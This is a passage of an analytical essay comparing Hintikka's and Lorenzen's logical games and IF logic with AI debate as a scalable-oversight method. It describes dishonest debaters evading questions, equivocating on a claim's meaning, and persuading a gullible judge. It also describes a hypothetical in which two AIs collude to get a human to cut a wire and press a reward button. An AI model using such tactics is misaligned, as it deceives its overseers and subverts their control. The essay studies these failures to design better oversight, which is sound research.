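| None | Training changes how the debaters play | **No match** |
| None | A debater misleads the judge | **No match** |

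## The case that debate is a different kind of game

Hintikka's game and AI debate have matching rules for who moves, what they may choose, and how a play ends, but they serve different purposes. Hintikka's game defines truth, and a sentence can be true even if nobody plays the game. People hold a debate because they don't yet know the answer. Some logicians have long doubted that logical games explain anything about real arguments, and most of their doubts apply to AI debate too.

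### What a player achieves by winning

The logician Wilfrid Hodges asks of every logical game what a player achieves by winning it. He calls this the Dawkins question, after the biologist Richard Dawkins, who asked whose good the "purposes" in evolutionary stories serve. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic and games, Hodges says an answer must describe a realistic situation in which someone is trying to do something intelligible, and in which doing it is the same as winning. Mathematicians can ignore the question, but anyone who explains truth by saying that the verifier is trying to win needs to answer it.

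Hintikka's answer was seeking and finding. *Language-Games as a Focal Notion in Language Theory* illustrates the idea with the definition of a continuous function, which says that, given any margin of error, one can find a distance within which the function stays inside that margin. Here "one can find" replaces "there is", and "given any" replaces "for every". The verifier needs a winning strategy because Nature, her hostile opponent, may never give her the object she is looking for.

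Hodges objects that Nature's motives make no difference, and that no move in the game corresponds to a search, since the verifier just names an object. *Four paradigms for logical games* (Hodges 2010) adds a more general problem. We can describe a player with a winning strategy as wanting to win, because the strategy gives that player what they would need. But if a player has no winning strategy, nothing in the formal game corresponds to their wish to win.

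This matters more for debate than Hodges's complaint about Nature, because a judge has reason to trust Alice's answer only if Bob wanted to beat her and failed.

The Dawkins question is easy to answer for AI debate, because the winner gets the judge's vote and, with it, the reward. It is harder to explain why the vote should go to the debater who is right.

In *Why play logical games?* (2009), the philosopher Mathieu Marion looks for a better answer than Hintikka's, building on theories of assertion by Michael Dummett and Robert Brandom. For Brandom, people who assert something owe reasons to anyone who asks for them. In the resulting game, one player asserts, the other asks for reasons, and the first wins by meeting every request. This describes Alice and Bob much better than a story about Nature does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022), rivals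 in such a game can also share a goal, such as working out the truth. But meeting every request shows only that a claim is well supported, not that it is true.

### Lorenzen's dialogues

Around the time Hintikka was developing his game, Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed one that looks more like an argument. A Proponent states a thesis and an Opponent challenges it. Hodges compares the game to an oral exam in which the examiner picks which part of a claim the candidate must prove.

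| Statement | Challenge | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ask for A, or ask for B | State that part |
| A or B | Ask which | State A or state B |
| If A, then B | State A | State B |
| Not A | State A | None, though the defender may attack A |
| For every x, A(x) | Name an object | State A of that object |
| There is an x such that A(x) | Ask which | Name an object and state A of it |

In Lorenzen's game, the same player chooses for "and", "or" and the quantifiers as in Hintikka's. The big difference is that Lorenzen's game has no model to settle atomic statements. Instead, the Proponent may assert one only if the Opponent already has. A player with no legal move left loses.

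Take the thesis "if p and q, then p". The Opponent challenges it by stating "p and q". The Proponent asks for the left part, so the Opponent has to state p. The Proponent can now state p herself. The Opponent has nothing left to attack, so the Proponent wins without either player finding out whether p is true.

A winning strategy for the Proponent therefore shows that the thesis is valid, meaning true in every model. Hintikka's verifier needs a winning strategy for only one particular model, and may need a different strategy for another model. Saarinen (1981), in *Dialogue Semantics Versus Game-Theoretical Semantics*, treats this as the main difference between the two approaches.

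Saarinen's example is "p or not p". Let p be "a flight to Bali leaves today".

| Rules | What happens | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Hintikka, on a day with a flight | The verifier picks p | Verifier |
| Hintikka, on a day without one | The verifier picks "not p", the players swap roles, and her opponent has to defend p | Verifier |
| Lorenzen, intuitionistic rules | The Proponent cannot state p yet, so she states "not p"; the Opponent states p; she has no reply | Opponent |
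| Lorenzen, classical rules | The same, but she then returns to the Opponent's first question and answers p, which he has now stated | Proponent |

In intuitionistic logic, proving "A or B" requires proving one of the two. The rules of the intuitionistic game let a player answer only the latest open challenge, so the Proponent can't go back and change an earlier answer. The classical rules let her change it, so she can win with "A or not A" without finding out which is true.

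On a day with no flight, Hintikka's verifier wins the game for "not p" alone, but Lorenzen's Proponent loses under either set of rules, because the Opponent states p and the Proponent has no reply. The formal game cannot settle an ordinary matter of fact. Verifying that some UCLA linebacker weighs over 250 pounds, for example, requires finding a linebacker and checking his weight. Hintikka called Lorenzen's dialogues "parlour games" for this reason, and Saarinen thinks the criticism is fair.

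AI debate combines features of Lorenzen's and Hintikka's games. Alice and Bob alternate strictly, as Lorenzen's players do, whereas Hintikka's verifier may move several times in a row, and they can also return to an earlier point. But the judge is supposed to check the leaf claim against the facts, as in Hintikka's game. If the judge accepted whatever both debaters had granted, a win would show only that the answer follows from their shared assumptions, which could be false.

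Hodges is harsher on Lorenzen than on Hintikka. When the Opponent "attacks" "A and B" by picking one half, he spares the Proponent the work of proving the other. Hodges concludes that no sensible motive fits the Opponent's role. In a published exchange with Erik Krabbe, Hodges argues that games give logicians useful metaphors but explain very little. Krabbe replies that rational discussion may be more basic than proof. He also proposes a standard for winning a dialogue that lies between winning a single play and presenting a full winning strategy. AI debate could use a standard like this, since its judge sees one transcript and wants to draw a conclusion about all the other ways the debate could have gone.

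### Games of truth and games of inquiry

Hintikka (1998), in *The games of logic and the games of inquiry*, warns against mixing up three kinds of game. Semantic games define truth in a model, games of formal proof establish logical truth, and games of inquiry model what people do when they verify or falsify something. An inquirer takes the meaning of truth for granted and tries to learn particular truths.

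He describes confusing semantic games with games of inquiry as a form of Meno's paradox. In Plato's dialogue, Meno asks how anyone can search for a thing without already knowing what it is. If truth were whatever an inquiry ends with, inquirers would have no independent idea of what they were looking for.

By this classification, AI debate is a game of inquiry. The judge wants to learn which answer is right, and the designers need a standard of "right" that does not depend on who won, because otherwise they could not say that a debate had reached the wrong answer. This is a good reason not to treat debate as a definition of truth, but a weaker reason to reject the semantic game as a model of debate's structure, because an inquiry can follow the same branching pattern as a definition.

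### Claims with no fixed logical form

In a semantic game, the sentence determines who moves next. One of Irving and colleagues' sample questions is "Should we interview Eve?", and neither "yes" nor "no" contains a quantifier. English doesn't settle whether "yes" means that there is a good enough reason to interview her or that every objection to interviewing her has an answer. On the first reading, Alice should move first and supply the reason. On the second, Bob should move first and supply an objection.

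A debater can exploit this freedom. In an online discussion of his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski gives a toy example, in which the sums stand for claims too hard for the judge to check directly. Alice says 2 + 2 is 4, because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Bob says it is 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. Alice asks which of her steps is wrong. Bob replies that he can't tell, since her argument may be very long, and asks which of *his* steps is wrong. If she disputes 2 + 3 = 6, he can say that 2 + 4 = 7 and 2 + 3 must be one less. He can continue like this until time runs out.

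Hintikka's rules don't allow this. The falsifier has to pick one part of the verifier's claim and can't offer an argument of his own. Unlike a dialogue, the game is also guaranteed to end because each move leads to a simpler sentence, as Saarinen points out.

Barnes and Christiano gave their human debates an explicit recursive structure, while *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports on free-text debates, which leave more room for ambiguity and evasion.

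### Two rival answers

Hintikka's players defend a sentence and its negation, so exactly one of them is right. In the holiday example, Alice defends Alaska and Bob defends Bali, and both could be wrong. If the judge would like Hawaii better than either, but prefers Bali to Alaska, Bob can win with a wrong answer.

Reading Alice's claim as "for every destination y, Alaska is at least as good as y" repairs much of this. Bali is then Bob's choice of y, an ordinary move for the falsifier. Irving and colleagues note that if the judge can rank any two destinations and both players play perfectly, Alice can win a two-round debate only by opening with the best destination, because Bob would otherwise name a better one.

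With the repair, Bob's win shows only that Alaska is not the best destination, not that Bali is. This makes no difference under perfect play, because Alice would have opened with Hawaii. But neither debater plays perfectly during training, so the judge can end up rewarding Bob for Bali, which is a wrong answer.

The judge must also have a top choice, an option they like at least as much as every other. Suppose the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali, and Alaska to Hawaii. Bob can then beat any opening suggestion, so training would reward whoever speaks second. Under the formula, no destination is best, which is correct, but the traveller still has to choose one.

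Designers nevertheless have a reason to use rival answers. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Vojtech Kovarik observes that people find it much easier to compare two options than to score one on an absolute scale. In his simplest version of debate, Alice answers while Bob attacks, then they swap roles, and finally the judge chooses the better answer. Each half resembles a semantic game, with a claim and someone trying to refute it, but the final comparison is not part of either game. This difficulty disappears for a yes-or-no question, because "no" is the negation of "yes".

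### Winning without persuading anyone

Hintikka's verifier wins if R(a, b) holds in the model, even if she could not explain why it holds or persuade anyone that it does. Debate can turn out differently, as an example from Demski shows. Suppose Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, and no evidence of the meal survives. The defender of "Plato ate fish" would immediately win a semantic game about that day, but she would have no evidence to offer in a debate.

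Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replies in the same discussion that the honest answer is that nobody can tell from the information available. That seems right, but it changes the goal of debate to finding the answer that people could justify with the debaters' help, which can differ from the true answer.

A judge can also accept something false. Demski imagines a person choosing a delivery route with an AI's help, who approves any route the AI describes as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length. The AI's opening statement then needn't contain a good route. One can still write the debate as ∃x∀y H(q, x, y), as in the PSPACE argument, and one debater still has a winning strategy. But H now stands for this gullible person, so the formula describes what debaters could get the person to accept, which may have little to do with routes.

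How often real judges fail like this is an empirical question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges did better with two opposed debaters than with a single adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time.

### Should one debater's gain be the other's loss?

Both games are zero-sum, and Demski's essay proposes changing this for debate. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome would be terrible by our standards, someone could explain to us why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater, and assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own.

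In his version, the judge scores each statement as it comes, assuming that nobody will refute it. A debater gains 1 point for a statement that seems to defeat the previous one, and the other debater loses 2. A debater loses no points for conceding.

In his example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. Alice suggests buying a kitten. Bob objects that the person may have to move to a flat that bans pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. The judge is convinced, so Bob gains 1 and Alice loses 2. Alice replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. Alice gains 1, Bob loses 2, and he concedes.

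The uneven scores are meant to make a beaten debater give up. Let p be the chance that a dishonest reply goes unrefuted, either because the debate ends or because the opponent can't refute it. If a refuted reply lost only 1 point, the liar would gain 1 and then lose it again, averaging p points, so lying would always beat conceding. With a loss of 2, the average is 2p − 1, so lying beats conceding only when p is above 50%. At p = 10%, the liar's average falls from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 0.8.

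Demski sees another advantage. In an ordinary debate with opposed answers, one side usually has to argue for something false. If researchers could detect lying inside a neural network, penalising it would cripple that side. In Demski's game both debaters are supposed to be honest, so the penalty would make sense.

Kovarik argues that fully opposed rewards are essential. Suppose a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if confusion means a draw, but will keep quiet if the designers punish both sides for confusing the judge. In general, once the two debaters can raise or lower their combined reward, each has a reason to hold back criticism of the other.

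The kitten debate shows the problem in Demski's own scoring. Alice and Bob both finish with −1, but if Bob had conceded at the start, both would have finished with 0 and the person would have heard no objection to the kitten. Demski acknowledges that his game can resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can gain a little by hurting the other a lot.

Shah adds that a dishonest first speaker may get away with a lie because the second fears that the first will answer an honest objection with another lie. If every argument, honest or not, has a defeater that convinces the judge, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. But if dishonest debaters eventually run out of replies, and the debate is long enough for that to happen, the ordinary zero-sum rule already favours honesty. Demski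 later added a note to the essay conceding that he had given little argument for the uneven scores. He still hoped that false defeaters might be harder to find in training, even if they always exist.

The argument for zero-sum scoring is the stronger one in this exchange, but scoring debaters this way does not guarantee that their goals will be opposed. A commenter on Kovarik's essay imagines a judge who presses a button only when the first of two AIs wins. Training might teach the first AI to want the button pressed and the second to want no current in the wire. They could then cooperate by persuading the judge to cut the wire and press the button. Kovarik treats this as a separate problem that designers have to solve for any advanced AI. It can't arise in Hintikka's game, because the definition of the game fixes the players' aims.

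### How defenders of the semantic reading reply

The best reply is that a debate's rules can supply the logical form that ordinary claims lack. Li and colleagues describe a provably correct protocol as a set of rules that constrain the debaters and tell the judge how to evaluate their arguments. Alice breaks her claim into parts and the rules require Bob to dispute one of them, so nobody has to find a hidden quantifier in "we should interview Eve".

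Shah argues for honesty by supposing that the right answer has a finite tree of supporting claims, and that the judge can check every leaf claim and whether each larger claim follows from those below it. Alice states the first layer, and Bob must concede or dispute one part. If he disputes a part, Alice states the layer below it, and so on until they reach a leaf claim, which the judge checks and decides in her favour. Alice therefore has what amounts to a winning strategy for the verifier.

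Demski accepts the argument if Bob has to follow Alice's tree. That requirement rules out the 2 + 2 trick, but a loosely written rule might still let Bob steer the debate into his own argument. Shah suggests exploring both debaters' trees in parallel, which would at most double the work. The tree also has to be shallow enough for the debate to reach a leaf, and Shah doubts that every question has such a tree within a fixed depth limit.

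On persuasion, Shah reads the complexity results more modestly. He thinks they indicate roughly how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, but he does not take them to prove anything about safety in messy situations. On this reading, the semantic game models debate with a reliable judge and does not cover Demski's gullible route-planner.

Theorists still start from the alternating formula behind the PSPACE theorem, as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) does. But the paper argues that the theory should centre on learning, and it treats the step from this formula to human supervision of PSPACE problems as merely tempting.

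## What hidden moves do to the verifier-falsifier game

The alternating formula behind debate theory describes a game in which each player sees every earlier move. In ∀x∃y R(x, y), the verifier knows x when she chooses y. Hintikka and Sandu's independence-friendly (IF) logic makes this optional by adding the notation (∃y/∀x), which means "there is a y that does not depend on x".

Mathematicians were already making this distinction in words. A function is continuous if, for every point a and every margin of error ε, there is a distance δ such that moving less than δ away from a changes the function's value by less than ε. It is uniformly continuous if δ may depend on ε but not on a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on IF logic writes uniform continuity as ∀a∀ε(∃δ/∀a)∀x, followed by the condition on the distances. The function x² is continuous but not uniformly continuous. With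 a margin of 1, a distance of 0.4 works around 1, but around 1,000 the distance must be below 0.0005. Any δ the verifier picks without seeing a will fail for some large a.

### The slash limits strategies, not moves

The slash restricts the verifier's strategies without changing the rules of play, as in the hidden-move version of the three-arrow game in the first section.

The standard example is ∀x(∃y/∀x) x = y on a model with two objects, 0 and 1. The falsifier picks x, then the verifier picks y without seeing x and wins if the two match. Game theorists call this Matching Pennies.

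| | Verifier picks 0 | Verifier picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Falsifier picks 0** | Verifier wins | Falsifier wins |
| **Falsifier picks 1** | Falsifier wins | Verifier wins |

Without the slash, the verifier has four strategies: always pick 0, always pick 1, copy the falsifier, or pick the opposite. Copying always wins, so ∀x∃y x = y is true. The slash doesn't change the payoffs, but it rules out copying and picking the opposite, since both depend on x. Each of the two remaining strategies loses if the falsifier picks the other number, so the verifier has no winning strategy. The falsifier doesn't have one either, because the verifier may pick the same number he does.

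If the players could see everything, a two-move game would be determined, meaning that one of them would have a winning strategy. The proof of this fails here at the verifier's move. She has a winning reply in each position, 0 after 0 and 1 after 1, but she can't tell which position she is in, and no single reply wins in both.

### Sentences that are neither true nor false

IF logic keeps Hintikka's definitions of truth and falsity. Under these definitions, the Matching Pennies sentence is neither true nor false on a model with two objects, because hidden moves make certain functions unavailable. Hintikka did not add a third truth value to get this result.

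The law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", fails as well. Let φ be the Matching Pennies sentence. The verifier has to choose one half. If she chooses φ, she has to match a number she can't see. If she chooses "not φ", the players swap roles, and she picks a number and wins only if her opponent, who can't see it, fails to match it. She can't guarantee a win in either game. In the Bali example of the previous section, the verifier could choose the right half by checking whether there was a flight, but here no fact about the two-object model would help her.

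So "not true" no longer means "false", and logicians need two kinds of negation. A sentence's role-swapping negation, which is Hintikka's, is true when the falsifier can win the original game, while its contradictory negation is true whenever the verifier can't. The two agree in first-order logic, where one player can always win. On the two-object model, the contradictory negation of the Matching Pennies sentence is true and the role-swapping negation isn't. Contradictory negation has no rule of play, because it is a claim about the whole game and its strategies. IF logic can express it only for sentences that are true in the same models as some first-order sentence.

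The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic and games points out that Hintikka's justification for reading "not" as a role swap relied on determinacy, so it does not carry over to IF logic. Hintikka replied that swapping roles was the correct meaning of "not" all along and needed no justification. His reply keeps the role-swap rule, but it doesn't restore the inference a debate judge would want to make, from "Alice could not defend her claim" to "her claim is false".

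Comparing three sentences on the two-object model shows how much depends on who sees what.

| Sentence | What the players see | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x∃y x = y | The verifier sees x before picking y | True |
| ∀x(∃y/∀x) x = y | Neither sees the other's pick | Neither |
| ∃y∀x x = y | The falsifier sees y before picking x | False |

The sentences ∀x(∃y/∀x) x = y and ∃y∀x x = y are true in exactly the same models, those with only one object, because in both games the verifier has to choose y without knowing x. With two or more objects, the second sentence is false, because the falsifier sees y and can choose a different x. The first is neither true nor false, because the falsifier has to choose x without seeing y and can't be sure of avoiding it. So in IF logic, the models in which a sentence is true do not determine the models in which its role-swapping negation is true. The encyclopedia's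 IF entry reports an extreme case that John Burgess found in 2003, in which two sentences are true in the same models but no model makes both of their negations true.

### How a player can signal to herself

Suppose we add a seemingly useless move to Matching Pennies, giving ∀x∃z(∃y/x) x = y. The verifier now picks an object z, knowing x, and then picks y without seeing x. The winning condition doesn't mention z, but she can win every time by setting z equal to x and then y equal to z. Logicians call this signalling. Bridge partners do something similar when they use public bids to tell each other about their cards.

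Whether this counts as a winning strategy depends on the version of the logic. Hintikka built strategies from Skolem functions, which take only the opponent's moves as input. In his version, written with (∃y/∀x), the verifier can't consult z, so she still has to name a fixed y and the sentence is undetermined. Hodges lets a strategy use any earlier move, including the player's own, unless the slash forbids it, so in his version the sentence is true. Hodges calls his version "slash logic", but most later authors call it IF logic too, which has caused much confusion.

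The choice between the versions makes no difference when players see everything, because a verifier who knows all of the falsifier's moves can work out her own earlier moves from her strategy. If x is hidden from her, she can no longer work out her earlier choice of z when it depended on x.

*On existential declarations of independence in IF Logic* (Barbero, 2012) examines when it matters that a player can't see her own earlier choices. If the slash hides z as well as x, z can no longer signal the value of x, and the sentence is undetermined on every model with at least two objects. But in ∃x(∃y/x) x = y, the game from the first section, she can still win without seeing her earlier choice, by choosing 0 both times.

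Hintikka's stricter version does not stop every signal. In ∀x((∃y/∀x) x = y or (∃y/∀x) x = y), both halves of the "or" are the same condition, which the verifier could not guarantee when it appeared only once. On the two-object model, she can choose the left half when x is 0 and the right half when x is 1. The half she is in then reveals x, so she can always match it by picking 0 for y in the left half and 1 in the right, and the sentence is true.

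A debate offers many more places to put a signal than this sentence does. If the rules hide a fact from a debater at one stage but let the debater use it to choose words at an earlier stage, those words may reveal the fact later. A designer who wants real independence has to control what debaters can read at later stages, which is harder than forbidding the use of one fact.

### What a fixed sentence can express when moves are hidden

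IF logic can express more than first-order logic. Reordering the quantifiers can sometimes replace a single slash, at least as far as truth is concerned. But no reordering can express ∀x∃y∀z(∃w/∀x) R(x, y, z, w), in which y depends only on x and w depends only on z. One of Hintikka's examples from English is "Some relative of each villager and some relative of each townsman hate each other", on the reading where one chooses the townsman's relative without knowing which villager was picked.

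The sentence is true if there are functions f and g such that R(a, f(a), c, g(c)) holds for every a and c. Existential second-order logic consists of statements like this one, which say that there are functions or relations satisfying a first-order condition. Given the axiom of choice, IF logic has the same expressive power. Ronald Fagin proved in 1974 that on finite models, existential second-order logic defines exactly the properties in NP. The functions serve as the proof in the definition of NP. They may be hard to find, but once someone has written them out, a checker can test them against all the falsifier's moves.

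In a map-colouring version of the game, the falsifier names a country, and the verifier gives it one of three colours. He then names a country again, possibly the same one, and she colours it without knowing the first country or the colour she gave it. She loses if she gives one country two colours or gives two neighbours the same colour. In Hintikka's notation, the game has the prefix ∀x∃u∀y(∃v/∀x), where x and y are the countries and u and v are their colours.

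If the verifier could remember the first country, she could win on every map by colouring it red and the second one blue, or red again if the falsifier named the same country twice. Because she can't remember it, she needs a fixed colour for each country that works whichever pair he names. She therefore has a winning strategy only if three colours are enough for the whole map, which they aren't if four countries all border one another. Deciding whether three colours are enough is among the hardest problems in NP, whereas an algorithm can check any fixed first-order sentence on a finite model in polynomial time by trying all the picks.

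This extra power comes from forgetting. In the map game, the verifier knew the first country when she chose its colour but had forgotten it by the time she chose the next colour. Barbero proves that IF sentences in which the verifier never loses knowledge she once had can express nothing beyond first-order logic. Debaters who write at the same time and then read each other's statements don't forget anything, so simultaneous statements alone seem unlikely to add this power to debate. Forgetting is more relevant to cross-examination, which hides a debater's answers from copies of that debater.

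Fagin's theorem also implies that IF logic can express the contradictory negation of each of its sentences on finite models exactly when NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Whether the two classes are equal is an open problem. If they differ, then P and NP differ too.

### Why the meaning of a slash needs several plays

Tarski's definition works out the truth of a sentence from its parts, with one choice of values for the variables at a time. The slash breaks this compositional method. In the part (∃y/∀x) x = y, for example, y = 0 makes x = y true when x is 0, and y = 1 makes it true when x is 1. The problem appears only when we require the same y in both cases, as the slash does.

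Hintikka took this as evidence that compositional methods were the wrong tool, since the meaning of (∃y/∀x) depends on a quantifier outside it. Hodges showed in 1997 that one can still evaluate IF sentences part by part, using sets of combinations of values instead of one combination at a time. In Matching Pennies, this means evaluating x = 0 and x = 1 together, and no single y works for both. Peter Cameron and Hodges proved in 2001 that no compositional method using one combination of values at a time can work. Hintikka was unimpressed and remarked that one can always save compositionality by being ruthless enough about what to include in the meanings of the parts.

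### The value of a game that nobody can be sure to win

A player without a winning strategy can choose at random. If the verifier in Matching Pennies tosses a fair coin, she wins half the time whatever the falsifier does. The falsifier can keep her from winning more often by tossing a coin himself. The value of the game is therefore 1/2, which is the best chance of winning she can guarantee by choosing among her strategies at random.

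With n objects, the verifier can guarantee a 1/n chance of winning by picking each object with probability 1/n, and the falsifier can keep her from doing better by randomizing the same way. In the three-arrow model from the first section, where she has to answer without seeing x, the game's value to her is 1/3. If we delete the arrow from 3 to 1, the value falls to 0, because the falsifier can always pick 3 and win, whether or not she sees his choice.

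John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that every finite two-player win-lose game has a value, which here is both the highest probability of winning that the verifier can guarantee and the lowest to which the falsifier can hold the verifier. *Linear Programming Tools for Analyzing Strategic Games of Independence-Friendly Logic and Applications* (Sevenster, 2018) uses this theorem to give every IF sentence a value on every finite model, an approach called equilibrium semantics. True sentences still have value 1 and false sentences value 0. Undetermined sentences have values strictly between 0 and 1, because a random mixture of strategies can win with certainty against every opponent only if each strategy in the mixture is itself a winning strategy.

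Some of these values answer practical questions. In one of Sevenster's games, each player secretly writes down a list of m numbers from 0 to n − 1. They add the two lists entry by entry, wrapping around to 0 at n, and the verifier wins if two of the sums are equal. Either player can make the sums random by choosing their own numbers at random, so neither can guarantee better odds than chance. The value is the probability that two people in a group of m share a birthday in a year of n days, which is about 51% for 23 people and 365 days.

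It is less clear what a value means for the original sentence. Sevenster acknowledges that nobody has coherently interpreted it as a kind of meaning. If we describe the verifier in Matching Pennies as trying to show that the model has only one object, then the falsifier is trying to establish something impossible, because the sentence is false in no model. A value of 1/2 means that the verifier can win half the time, which doesn't imply that the sentence is half true.

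Values are also useful when the restriction comes from the players instead of the notation. *Changing a semantics (2014)* points out that if we allow only some of the mathematically possible strategies, as we might for real agents, a determined game can become undetermined, and random strategies then provide a solution again.

### Debates in which both sides speak at once

Several debate experiments have used simultaneous statements. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept all three rounds simultaneous, so each AI debater saw only the earlier rounds. They did this because earlier work had found that taking turns can bias the judge towards the second speaker. They also swapped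 the order in which the judge read the two statements. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but the experiment did not include turn-based debates for comparison, so it can't show how hiding statements affects accuracy.

Taking turns gives the last speaker an advantage because, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs (2024)* notes, they can rebut their opponent's final argument without facing a rebuttal themselves. Speaking simultaneously removes this advantage, but it can also take away a sure win from the debater who is right.

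Suppose Alice correctly claims that a bridge design is safe. Bob can object that it would fail in high wind or under heavy traffic. Alice has a good answer to each objection, but each debater can address only one topic in the last round. The judge sides with Bob if his objection goes unanswered.

| | Bob objects about wind | Bob objects about traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice answers about wind** | Alice wins | Bob wins |
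| **Alice answers about traffic** | Bob wins | Alice wins |

This game is Matching Pennies. Whoever speaks last can always win, because Alice can answer whichever objection Bob raised and Bob can raise whichever one she didn't answer. If they write simultaneously, each can guarantee only an even chance of winning. The bridge is equally safe in all three cases, so the order of speaking affects who wins but not which answer is correct. In the notation used for the PSPACE argument, Alice can guarantee a win in the simultaneous game only if ∀y(∃x/∀y) H(q, x, y) is true, where y is Bob's objection, x is her answer and H is the judge. This formula is neither true nor false, even though q has a correct answer.

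The value need not be 1/2. Suppose the judge sees through an unanswered traffic objection 60% of the time but never sees through an unanswered wind objection. Alice should then answer the wind objection with probability 5/7, and she wins 5/7 of the debates (about 71%). Bob should raise the traffic objection 5/7 of the time, even though it is weaker, because Alice is less likely to have answered it.

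A designer can fix this example by adding a turn for Alice to answer, or by telling the judge to ignore objections first raised in the last round. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* uses sealed opening statements followed by turns, which does less damage than a sealed final round because the debaters can still respond to each other's openings.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) also limits hidden moves to the start. Its debaters choose answers simultaneously and then argue in turns. For any pair of answers, the argument is a perfect-information game with a definite value, so the whole debate reduces to a single payoff table with one value for each pair.

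Kovařík and Carey also suggest using the last speaker's advantage to test a debate by reversing the speaking order. If this changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. In their simplified debates, the debaters reveal facts and the judge estimates a quantity between 0 and 1. Suppose that under the best play the judge ends at 0.3 when the debater arguing for a low number speaks last, and at 0.7 when the other one does. Any answer between 0.3 and 0.7 is then optimal for a debater to give, so in the worst case the outcome is off by at least 0.2, half the gap. Making the statements simultaneous or choosing the order at random would treat the two debaters equally, but it wouldn't remove the gap that caused the error.

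Simultaneous statements cause little trouble when the best statement doesn't depend on what the opponent writes. Heckett and Conitzer design rules that meet this condition in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025). In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher productivity. One economist can cite 32 supporting cases and the other only 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist is which and has time to check only four cases from each.

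Both economists can supply four cases, so the politician can't tell from the cases alone who is right. But the politician could announce a random ranking of all possible sets of four and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases has 35,960 sets to choose from, and the one with 8 has only 70, so the economist with 8, who is wrong, would win about 0.2% of the time. Neither has to guess what the other will do, because each does best by submitting their own highest-ranked set. The method works only if having more cases is a sign of being right and the politician can verify the cases.

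Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between debate protocols. In their protocol, honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol guarantees only that every dishonest strategy has some reply that beats it, and different strategies may require different replies. In Matching Pennies, too, each of the falsifier's strategies has a reply that beats it, but no single reply beats both.

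### What one verdict tells the judge

A judge in the bridge debate has to name a winner, even though neither debater has a winning strategy. Suppose Alice's claim is right in 50 of 100 such debates, and that she wins 25 of those 50 and loses every debate in which her claim is wrong. If she wins, the judge can be certain that she was right. If Bob wins, there is still a one in three chance that she was right, since 25 of his 75 wins came against a correct claim. Bob's wins therefore depend partly on which topics the two debaters happened to pick.

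Repeating the debate helps, because if Alice is right and both debaters choose their topics afresh each time, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing ten in a row. Training also averages over many debates, so it can still reward her for being right, provided she would win less often if she were wrong. A value of 1/2 is therefore a bigger problem for someone who needs an answer from a single debate than for someone training a debater. Heckett and Conitzer measure a rule by the chance that the wrong side wins. In debate, the facts determine who ought to win before anyone plays, so this measure gives the game value a clear meaning that it lacks in IF logic.

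The judge also can't tell from one transcript whether the debaters were unable to see each other's statements. The encyclopedia's IF entry makes a similar point about semantic games, that it makes no sense to call one move independent of another based on a single play. If Bob objects about wind and Alice answers about wind, she may have guessed or she may have read his statement. If he chose his topics by tossing a coin and she matched him ten times out of ten, the judge would have good reason to think she had read his statements. With only one debate, the judge has to rely on whoever enforced the rules.

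In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, a rule that made the liar name a false digit in advance kept it from choosing that digit based on the pixels the honest debater revealed. With or without the rule, each game the liar wins ends with the judge believing one wrong digit, so the rule's effect is visible only across many games.

Naming the digit aloud makes the liar's choice independent of the pixels, as a slash would, but it also lets the honest debater choose pixels knowing which digit to argue against. If the liar had written the digit in a sealed envelope, only the independence would remain.

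## Why debate designers hide information on purpose

Hiding moves can take away an honest debater's sure win, as in the bridge example. Some designers hide information anyway, because a dishonest debater who sees the whole debate can adapt each answer to it. Barnes and colleagues came to this view at OpenAI in late 2019, after honest debaters kept losing debates they should have won.

The debates used short, tricky physics questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other for a worse one. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early free-text debates did not work reliably, even with motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

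One problem was that dishonest debaters could evade questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. The team then made the debaters pick a single claim and argue only about that. This made it harder to change the subject, but a dishonest debater could still change what the words of a claim meant.

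### A claim with two meanings

Suppose an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but this doesn't imply a spill. Water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't.

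If the honest debater disputes the increase, the dishonest one says it meant the ice alone, and if the honest debater disputes the spill, it says it meant the ice and the air. The honest debater could explain the switch to the judge, but each argument had a limit of 250 characters, and Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't work reliably.

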